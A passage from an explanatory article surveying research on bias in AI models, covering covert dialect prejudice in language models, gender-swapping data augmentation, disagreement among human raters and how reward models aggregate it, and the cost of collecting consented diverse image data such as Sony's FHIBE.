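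The method also removes wrong answers, so putting conflicting examples in separate batches can't explain all of the improvement. Separating them also can't reconcile two different answers to the same question, because both answers still change the same parameters a few steps apart. It may help mainly when two questions only look alike and the model needs time to learn the detail that distinguishes them.

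When a model had confidently learned a different answer in pretraining, Xue and colleagues gave it further pretraining on reliable texts about the subject and then repeated the fine-tuning. This raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

They also found that when a model trained on several datasets in sequence, what it had learned from the earliest ones tended to fade. Shuffling the data and giving more weight to the fading parts recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points of accuracy. Counter-examples can therefore overwrite earlier learning, but the order of training affects what disappears, and this may include things the developer wanted to keep.

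### Opinions about a group and about its dialect

Many developers also fine-tune models on human feedback. People, who don't always agree, rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer. This has improved language models' answers about African Americans, but Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that models still produced harsh judgements of people for writing in African American English.

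African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "I be so happy" describes something habitual. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and their translations into standard American English. They inserted each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, of which GPT-4 was the most recent. They found similar results with tweets that were not translations of each other.

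The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) lists the strongest associations. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in the dialect, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Most of the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in surveys of Americans since 1933.

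The models also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. Because no real trial looks like this, the direction of these differences matters more than the exact percentages.

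A general penalty for dialects or for mistakes couldn't adequately explain the results, according to further tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text.

Larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect, and their output was less negative when the prompt named African Americans, but their associations with the dialect were more negative. Similarly, more data improved image models' accuracy on rare subjects but did not remove their associations between gender and occupation.

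Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to examine the effect of human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models gave when asked directly about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives associated with African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. They write that human feedback "exacerbates the gap", which widened because the direct answers improved while the associations with the dialect didn't clearly change.

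Their explanation is that developers correct only the kind of racism they know about. Filters and human feedback remove much of the open racism, but common feedback datasets have no examples that would train a model to treat the two ways of writing equally. The dialect is also scarce in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major text collections. The same research found that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove it.

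More text in the dialect would probably help models process it, but is less likely to change their judgements of the people who write in it unless the new texts also connect the dialect with, say, professors and economists.

### Word pairs and decisions

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to look for associations that people don't report when asked. It measures how quickly someone sorts words when, for example, a group and a pleasant word share a key. Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the test for language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). Response times would mean little for a program, so they gave each model two names or group labels and a list of words, and instructed it to write one of the two next to each word.

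With the names Julia and Ben, and words about weddings and offices, the score is

(wedding words as a share of Julia's words) + (office words as a share of Ben's words) − 1.

The score is 1 if the model matches every word to the stereotype, 0 if it shows no pattern and −1 if it reverses the stereotype completely. The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) gives a typical answer from GPT-4 for school subjects. Five of the seven subjects it paired with "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it paired with "boy" were sciences or mathematics. The score for this answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

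GPT-4 had done well on standard bias tests. For instance, when a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, it correctly said so 98% of the time. On the new test, the eight models had statistically significant biases for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and the strongest were about race. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

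Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 tended to recommend the candidate with a Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic name for secretarial work and the one with a white name for an executive job. Bias was weaker when it considered one person at a time. When asked whether a female student should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times higher for each one-point increase in the word-pair score. But GPT-4 did the word-pair and decision tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second, and the link might be weaker if the tasks were separate.

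The test also forces a model to put one of the two names next to "wedding", even if it would treat Julia and Ben alike in ordinary use. The researchers warn against comparing models' scores with people's. They don't necessarily want a model with no such associations, since it might also be unable to detect a stereotype.

### Tests of newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both came out in 2025, so the results may not hold for the most recent models.

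The first experiment inserted different names into 211 short biographies and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and the advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points. The second experiment compared texts with the same content in African American English and standard English. All 19 models called writers of African American English hireable less often than writers of standard English, by an average of 30.5 points. They also called these writers educated less often, by 68.8 points, and 18 of the 19 called the African American English texts toxic more often.

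Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find, because swapping a name on a CV is a well-known test. The correction for names seems narrow, since the models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. Törnberg's explanation fits the results, but many of the models are closed, so outsiders can't check which examples their developers added.

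The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. The hiring questions used only 15 pairs of texts, and Törnberg wrote the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features instead of collecting them from speakers. Some of the penalty may be for informal writing in general, which the experiment didn't test separately.

### Possible reasons for the split

These results may mean that the models have two rules and context selects between them. In that case, pretraining produced the negative associations, and later training added favourable answers for prompts that mention race. A tweet in African American English does not resemble those prompts, so the older associations still apply, just as the old rule about nurses still applied to casual posts. Liu and Roth describe a similar dependence on context in multilingual models, which often answer the same question differently in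 different languages.

These rules may not strictly conflict, though, because they don't call for different outputs on the same input. A model could associate the words "African American" with one set of adjectives and the word "finna" (about to) with another, without connecting the two. Hofmann and colleagues found that each of the eight grammatical features they tested evoked negative stereotypes by itself. If the model's associations are separate in this way, improving its answers about African Americans might not change how it judges the dialect.

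Another possibility is that a model sometimes doesn't treat a prompt as being about race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a base model with an aligned version, which had further training to follow human values. The base model assigned "black" to negative words 64.1% of the time and the aligned version 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased. When the prompts included racial names, the figure for aligned models was 38.5%. The paper suggests that aligned models treat "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt is ambiguous. This might be why the most extreme results in Bai and colleagues' tests involved those two words, while names of African origin produced a weaker bias. It can't explain the results for dialect, because those prompts contained no colour words.

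Some of the difference may also come from the tests, because a model can give a careful answer to a direct question about a group but not when it has to choose between two names.

A training experiment could help distinguish these explanations. A developer could fine-tune a model on pairs of messages that have the same content and rating but are written in the two varieties of English, then test it on grammatical features and decisions that weren't in the training data. If the model had only lacked examples, the improvement should extend to these new cases. If it had learned another rule tied to context, the improvement would probably be limited to text like the training pairs. None of these dialect studies trained a model this way.

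### Swapping "he" and "she"

Researchers have tried something similar for gender, by making a second copy of each text with the gendered words swapped. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced this method, called counterfactual data augmentation. In the simplest version, described in *It's All in the Name* (2019), a program swaps the words in 124 pairs such as "man" and "woman". It copies a sentence about a woman cleaning a kitchen as one about a man cleaning a kitchen, and the model trains on both.

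If a doctor is "he" in 90 sentences and "she" in 10, adding a copy of every sentence with the gendered words swapped gives 100 of each. Collecting 80 more sentences about female doctors would also make the numbers equal, but the new sentences might differ from the old ones in style or subject. A model could then associate doctors with men in one kind of text and with women in the other. It can't do this with the swapped copies, because they differ from the originals only in the gendered words. Painting a man into one copy of a photograph and a woman into another had the same advantage for image classifiers.

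The best evidence that swapping works comes from programs that decide whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, a biased program tends to link "he" with the doctor even if the context points to the nurse. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, a 2024 survey, reports that swapping narrowed the accuracy gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and those that contradict them. The survey also describes an experiment that combined swapping with an existing method for removing bias from word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words). The combination removed the bias that the test measured, with very little loss of accuracy.

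Swapping gendered words roughly doubles the training data, and compiling the word lists can be expensive, according to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021). A simple program also produces nonsense, such as a man with menopausal hot flushes or a king called Elizabeth. The paper that introduced the method also proposed a version that avoids the second mistake by leaving a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person.

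The lists also limit what the model learns. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, accept that swapping reduces gender bias but say it doesn't generalise beyond the listed words. For instance, if a list includes "he" and "she" but not "waiter" and "waitress", swapping would produce some sentences that call a waitress "he" and leave the associations of the word "waitress" much as they were. They trained a model to rewrite whole sentences instead. Researchers are still working on the problem, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

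The method would be harder to apply to dialect. African American English differs from standard English in grammar as well as vocabulary, so a developer couldn't translate between them with a word list and would need people who know the dialect well.

### Fixing a model before fine-tuning

Many organisations fine-tune language models that others have pretrained. They would benefit if the original developer could remove a bias once and every later version stayed free of it.

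*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that some of the reduction in bias from one round of fine-tuning carried over to the next. The researchers first fine-tuned a model with a method for reducing bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without further precautions. They tried this on four tasks: detecting hate speech, detecting toxic language, predicting occupations from short biographies and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Because they reduced the bias during fine-tuning, the result is not direct evidence about changes to the pretraining text.

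Steed and colleagues (2022) examined the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that biases from pretraining carry over into the tasks for which people later fine-tune a model. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* warns against relying on the original developer to correct bias. Even if part of the developer's correction survives fine-tuning, the data for the new task can introduce a bias of its own.

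An unwanted association can also survive fine-tuning. *Position* cites recent work suggesting that bias from pretraining persists, and argues that corrections at the end of training may therefore have fundamental limits. Each stage of training could strengthen, preserve or weaken a bias, and researchers haven't traced these effects through the whole process.

Developers can predict a language model's pretraining loss fairly accurately from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, but no theory yet predicts how a change in the data will affect the model's social behaviour. *Position* gives the example of an image generator that ought to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Matching those percentages in the training images isn't enough, and the paper states that no current training method makes the generator's output match them.

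## Human raters who disagree about the right answer

Developers use human feedback to correct some of what a language model learns from contradictory text, but the people who give that feedback often contradict each other too. For a toxicity filter, several raters mark each comment as toxic or harmless, and the developer usually keeps the majority label. For a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

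Training data usually records which label or answer won, but not who chose it. The effect of recruiting more diverse raters therefore depends on how the training procedure combines their opinions.

### Toxicity labels and African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train toxicity filters. At least three paid raters labelled each of the 25,000 tweets in one collection, and five labelled each of the 100,000 in the other. Software used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

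Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. Among tweets that raters had not marked as offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3% as offensive if they were in the dialect and 9.0% if they were in English typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher for the dialect (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because both the raters and the classifier had marked most of those tweets as offensive. Among tweets that raters had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, the second classifier labelled 30.5% as harmless if they were in English typical of white users and 4.2% if they were in the dialect.

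All these figures take the raters' labels as correct. Sap and colleagues also compared the classifiers' predictions on other tweets without using labels. The first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. Among users who had stated their race, the gap was smaller (20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people). The comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups, which the researchers didn't test. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes another study from 2019, in which classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all predicted abuse more often for African American English.

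More tweets in the dialect wouldn't have helped if raters had labelled them the same way, just as more insurance claims didn't help the health scores. Changing the raters' instructions did help when Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 of the tweets to new raters. Those who weren't prompted to think about dialect or race said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among raters who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some raters in the last two groups may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

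Three-quarters of these raters were white, but balancing them by race would probably not have corrected these particular toxicity labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters' race made no difference to how toxic they considered posts in African American English, but their beliefs did. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

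Raters' backgrounds seem to matter more for other material. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Within each group, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

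### What a majority vote removes

Suppose 30% of raters consider a certain kind of joke toxic and the other 70% never do. The developer picks raters at random for each joke and keeps the majority label. The table shows how many of the jokes are labeled "toxic", both with these raters and after the developer recruits enough new ones to raise the minority to 45%.

| Raters per joke | Jokes labelled toxic, 30% minority | Jokes labelled toxic, 45% minority |
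|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 43% |
| 5 | 16% | 41% |
| 11 | 8% | 37% |

The minority raters are perfectly consistent, but their judgement appears in the data as occasional noise, and it appears less often when more raters label each joke. A classifier that picks the more likely label will call the jokes harmless in all six cases. Once these raters exceed 50%, it will call the jokes toxic regardless of what the other raters think, much as the best single cut-off jumped from one group's value to the other's.

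The majority label in a dataset can be far from what many raters think. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how closely individual raters agreed with the majority on eight tasks. When the task was to spot disgust in a text, 27 of the 82 raters had agreement scores below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 people who labelled texts as positive or negative also had very low agreement with the majority.

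The differences between demographic groups were much smaller. On the sentiment task, average agreement was 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters, while individuals within each group varied by about 0.26 around their group's average. Differences by gender and politics weren't statistically significant. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, argues that majority voting is a primary site of demographic discrimination and typically defaults to a Western, white and male view. The agreement figures above don't support such a strong claim alone, but they come from only one dataset with demographic information.

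Safety labels show more clearly how a group's consistent judgement can disappear when labels are combined. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that different groups of raters seemed to follow. Most groups had rules that flagged as unsafe some material the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn those rules. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) reports that combining labels in data about sexism can leave fewer examples of serious categories such as dehumanisation, and that trained models amplify this loss.

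Majority voting also makes classifiers look better than they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity classifier whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when researchers counted the labels of people outside the majority.

Combining labels is still reasonable, because raters misread instructions, get tired and click on the wrong line. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that only some dissenters are better informed than the majority or belong to the group that a statement targets, and it cites a finding that less experienced raters label more material as hate speech. Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, propose a way to look for conflicting rules before training. An analyst writes down candidate rules and tests which ones the data supports. If "medium accessibility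 means high quality" and "medium accessibility means low quality" are both significant, two raters may have understood the term in opposite ways, but the test doesn't show whether one of them was wrong.

### How a reward model adds up choices

A chatbot's reward model doesn't take a simple majority vote. It usually assumes that the probability of a rater choosing answer a over answer b is

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

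where u is the score it has to learn. If one answer scores a point more than another, the model expects raters to prefer it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters' choices also depend on something the model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an answer earns a point from each voter for every alternative that the voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

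For example, suppose group 1 ranks three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and group 2 ranks them B, C, A. If 70% of the raters are in group 1, A gets an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 points per rater, and B gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.

| Raters in groups 1 and 2 | A | B | C | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| 60% and 40% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B, A, C |

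Adding raters from group 2 changes the winner from A to B, although 60% of raters still prefer A to both B and C. B wins because everybody prefers it to C. The model's new ranking (B, A, C) matches neither group's. The winner switches when group 1 falls below two-thirds of the raters, and below that point further small changes in the mix don't change the winner.

More diverse raters did influence this model, arguably for the better, since group 2 puts A last while group 1 puts B second. But nobody chose this rule, and it has some odd effects. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won by 60% to 40%. Raters can also gain by lying. If everyone in group 1 claims to prefer C to B, then with the groups at 60% and 40% the scores become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and group 1 gets its favourite answer.

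Choices between two answers also don't show how much the difference matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If including the information leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off, the average gain is 1.2 units per user, but four out of five users prefer the answer without it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

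*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes a limit to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce an enormous number of answers and changes while developers collect the data. The example's exact arithmetic is therefore unlikely to hold in practice, but a reward model that can't identify the raters still has to merge their preferences.

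### Feedback from a wider range of people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a more varied group of raters for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and recorded who they were. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored the answers. Where participants came from affected which models they liked. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and one version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

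Kirk and colleagues then simulated choosing one model for everybody. They let small samples of participants pick the model they rated highest and checked how well it suited the rest. Larger samples were less likely to pick a poor model. In the US data, representative samples of 100 people made better choices for the country than samples of 100 men. Samples of 100 white people appeared to do even better for the population as a whole, but they left non-white people worse off.

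This is direct evidence that it matters who gives feedback, and that a good average can hide a loss for a minority. It also shows that a better sample can achieve little by itself, since participants in the US sample chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when they compared it with three others picked at random. The experiment selected among finished models, so it doesn't show how training on these ratings would have changed them.

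Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that diverse raters are of limited use if all the answers they see are alike. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that differed in values, with some more religious or traditional and others more secular. People's choices varied widely within every country, but 21 language models, writing in English, almost always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional answer. A religious person who asks for comfort after a death and gets four secular answers can't show that they would prefer a religious one.

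As a simple remedy, the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. To test the effect on training, they had a language model choose the answer to each of PRISM's prompts that best fitted a given set of values. Models fine-tuned with PRISM's original answers moved towards those values hardly more often than chance, while those fine-tuned with the more varied answers beat the original models about 70% to 90% of the time.

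More diverse data clearly helped in that test, and the added diversity was in the answers, because the same automatic judge made all the choices. However, each model learned only one set of values, so the test doesn't show how to serve people who want different things. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English, by 3,603 people. PRISM has one person per prompt, but in Community Alignment at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can separate disagreement about an answer from differences between prompts.

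### Keeping every rater's label

The easiest remedy is to stop merging labels before training. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing each rater's labels, with demographic details where that is responsible, so that people who use the data later can decide how to combine them.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement by fine-tuning seven models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping all the ratings lowered a toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority voting and 0.039 for using only the answers on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement is useful information. But averaging the ratings, which like majority voting leaves only one label per answer, lowered the score by almost as much (0.229). The advantage over majority voting may therefore come mostly from keeping some record of how strongly people felt. Using only unanimous answers also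 discarded most of the data, because raters differed in 85% of cases.

GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the toxicity in these tests, so the result doesn't show that each group of raters would find the answers less toxic. The choice of raters had a smaller effect than the method of combining their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

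Gordon and colleagues point out that even when the dataset keeps every rater's label, the largest group still dominates the average loss unless the model's input identifies whose label it is predicting. In the jokes example, the model would learn that 30% of the labels are "toxic" and still answer "harmless".

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A model can report that 30% instead of giving a single answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 15 teams predicted how people's labels would be distributed. In one item, four raters judged on a scale from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4, so the average, 1.25, doesn't match any rater's opinion.

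Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted this idea to reward models by having them predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had been told to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the training data didn't show which instruction applied. On prompts written to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The rate was 13.4% for a model that predicted a range and ranked answers by the low end of it, though this model was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers (66.2%, compared with 68.2%).

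The improvement came from the caution. Without it, the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts, more often than the standard model did. Such caution would also count against an answer that a few people strongly dislike and many others need. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the result may not apply to groups with different values.

A chatbot could also vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists this as one of three forms of pluralism, along with presenting several reasonable views and letting users steer the model towards a particular one. But if 70% of users want one answer and 30% want another, a chatbot that always gives the first satisfies 70% of them. A chatbot that doesn't know who is asking and picks at random in the same proportions satisfies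 58% on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to match a model's outputs to the distribution of human values, although many have measured the mismatch.

### Choosing a jury

A forum operator has to decide whether a comment stays even when people disagree about it. Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets the operator choose whose opinions count, for instance by specifying a jury of six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system learns to predict how each person in the training data would rate a new comment. It then draws many juries with the requested make-up, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.

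In "Jury Learning", 18 moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries whose predicted ratings would decide whether a comment was toxic. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found in a large toxicity dataset, and they changed 14% of the decisions. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. Modelling individuals didn't make the system worse at predicting the combined labels either, where its error was 0.27 against the classifier's 0.41.

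One objection is that the operator can still pick a jury that gives the desired result. But that choice is at least visible, which it isn't when a dataset's creators happen to recruit mostly white raters.

A model trained on raters' demographic traits may not learn how groups differ in their judgments. For *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters across five tasks, including offensiveness and safety. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions of that person's labels, but adding an identification number improved them much more. Neither helped for raters who weren't in the training data. The models had used unusual combinations of traits to recognise individuals and had learned little about the groups.

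This is less of a problem for Gordon and colleagues' system than for models that imitate a demographic group, because the system's jurors are real people whose past labels it has learned from. But it suggests that a few Black jurors can't stand in for Black users in general. The evidence is mixed, since one team in the 2025 contest reported clear gains from including raters' nationality and ethnicity, though its paper also noted the limitations of relying on such features. Past labels seem a safer guide. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of how a rater had labelled other texts, and the model could predict that rater's new labels effectively without retraining.

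*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* suggests adding the rules that only smaller groups follow to the majority's rules, instead of taking a vote. The system then flags whatever any group considers harmful. This makes sense where missing a harm is worse than a false alarm. But it would harm speakers of African American English, because a group that mistakes the dialect for abuse could get harmless posts flagged even if everyone else disagreed.

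### A reward model for each user

Personalising avoids having to combine preferences. In the three-answer example, group 1 would get A and group 2 would get B, whatever the mix of raters. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that separate reward models fitted each group of raters better than a shared one. It describes the work as preliminary and leaves open whether the gain is worth the extra computing.

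*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested leading reward models on individual users' preferences and found them far below the accuracy possible on the benchmark. Larger models weren't consistently better, which suggests that different training would help more than scale.

Personalising also takes a lot of data about each person. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, and most chatbot users give far less feedback. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's, for example when someone wants a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. Personalising also doesn't help when a decision applies to everyone, as when a forum deletes a comment, so moderators still have to decide whose judgement to follow.

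## What it costs to collect diverse data with consent

Many of the remedies discussed so far depend on new data from people, such as photographs of missing groups or ratings from a wider range of raters. Projects that collect such data rarely publish what they spent. When Xiang and colleagues compared their own dataset, Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with 27 other collections of pictures of people, they found cost information for only one. They published fairly detailed cost figures for FHIBE.

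FHIBE has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Three companies that recruit people online supplied 28,703 photographs for about $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more.

| Cost for each | Vendor fees only | With fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph collected | $10.75 | $26 |
| Photograph released | $30 | $74 |
| Person in the released dataset | $156 | $383 |

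These figures don't appear to include salaries. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and project managers worked on FHIBE at least part-time at various points over two to three years, with help from legal, privacy and IT staff. If those 25 people spent an average of a quarter of their time on it for two and a half years, at $150,000 a year each for full-time work, that would add $2.3 million and bring the cost to about $300 per released photograph.

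### Why Sony rejected most of the photographs

Only 36% of the photographs that Sony paid for ended up in the dataset. The researchers excluded 6,868 because they were of poor quality or didn't meet the specifications, and another 5,855, a fifth of all the photographs bought, because of problems with consent or copyright forms.

Sony's researchers removed a further 3,848 images because they suspected that the person pictured had not submitted them. Participants' median pay was 12 times the applicable minimum wage, and vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people. That gave dishonest participants a reason to submit strangers' photographs from the web. The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Higher pay for older participants may have led some people to submit photographs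 of older strangers, though the researchers can only speculate about motives.

Some photographs of this kind probably remain. After the main checks, a specialist searched the web for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14. At the same rate, searching for the other 1,617 would find about 57 more. A match doesn't prove fraud, because people also post their own pictures.

The consent process also affected who could take part. Participants had to pass a short English test to show that they could understand the forms, which excludes most people in many of the countries that image collections usually neglect. About 45% of FHIBE's photographs come from Africa and 72% from lower-middle-income countries, much higher shares than in most collections, but only 0.3%, or about 30 photographs, come from low-income countries.

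### From ten thousand photographs to a billion

At the vendor rate of $10.75 per photograph, a billion photographs would cost $10.75 billion. If Sony's rejection rate also applied, a billion usable ones would cost about $30 billion. The 400 million pictures used to train the first CLIP model would cost $4.3 billion at the vendor rate, before any rejections. Sony accepted at most ten photographs of each person, so with the same limit, at least 100 million people would have to sign consent forms for a billion photographs.

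This estimate is rough. FHIBE's photographs have unusually detailed labels, including outlines of body parts and clothing, and plain photographs bought in bulk would presumably cost less. But the price could rise as collectors ran out of people who were easy to recruit.

Sony intended FHIBE for benchmarking, not training. Xiang, who led the project, confirms this in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) and says that the terms of use forbid training race or gender classifiers on the dataset. A developer can use FHIBE to find out which people a model works poorly for, but would need other data to fix the problem.

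Consent is also easier to honour in a test set than in a training set. People in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony promises to remove their photographs and replace them with similar ones where possible. Deleting a photograph would not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

Photographs of objects cost much less than photographs of people. For *GeoDE* (2023), Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of everyday object. The 61,940 images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting researchers' time. The price per image includes quality checks and is a tenth of FHIBE's vendor rate. Workers were told to keep people out of the pictures, and only 0.78% of the images contained identifying information. Leaving people out avoided most of the problems that made FHIBE expensive, but it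 also made GeoDE unusable for testing face matchers.

### Nine photographs per group

The cost of each photograph limits how closely a test can examine small groups. Sorting FHIBE's photographs by pronoun, age group and skin tone produces 92 groups with a median of 42 photographs. Sorting them by ancestry as well produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine. These groups range in size from one photograph to 1,129.

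If a model fails on one of nine photographs, its measured error rate is 11%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 48%. Even that range is too narrow if the photographs show only two people, which is quite possible because most participants submitted several.

To measure an error rate of 10% to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 138 independent photographs from each group. Covering 1,234 groups would take roughly 170,000 photographs, or roughly $5 million in vendor fees at FHIBE's cost per released image. The true number of photographs would be somewhat lower because people with mixed ancestry count towards more than one group.

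Xiang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing only groups of at least ten people and applying a strict test of statistical significance. They found the largest differences in accuracy between groups that combined several traits. Some of that would be expected by chance, since small groups produce more extreme averages, but the significance test should have removed many of the false positives.

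The groups that were served best and worst also differed between models. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on fairly light-skinned people of African ancestry who use he/him, while another detector, MTCNN, did worst on people of European ancestry with medium skin who use he/him. So a developer can't collect data only for the groups that someone else found were badly served.

### What dataset curators report

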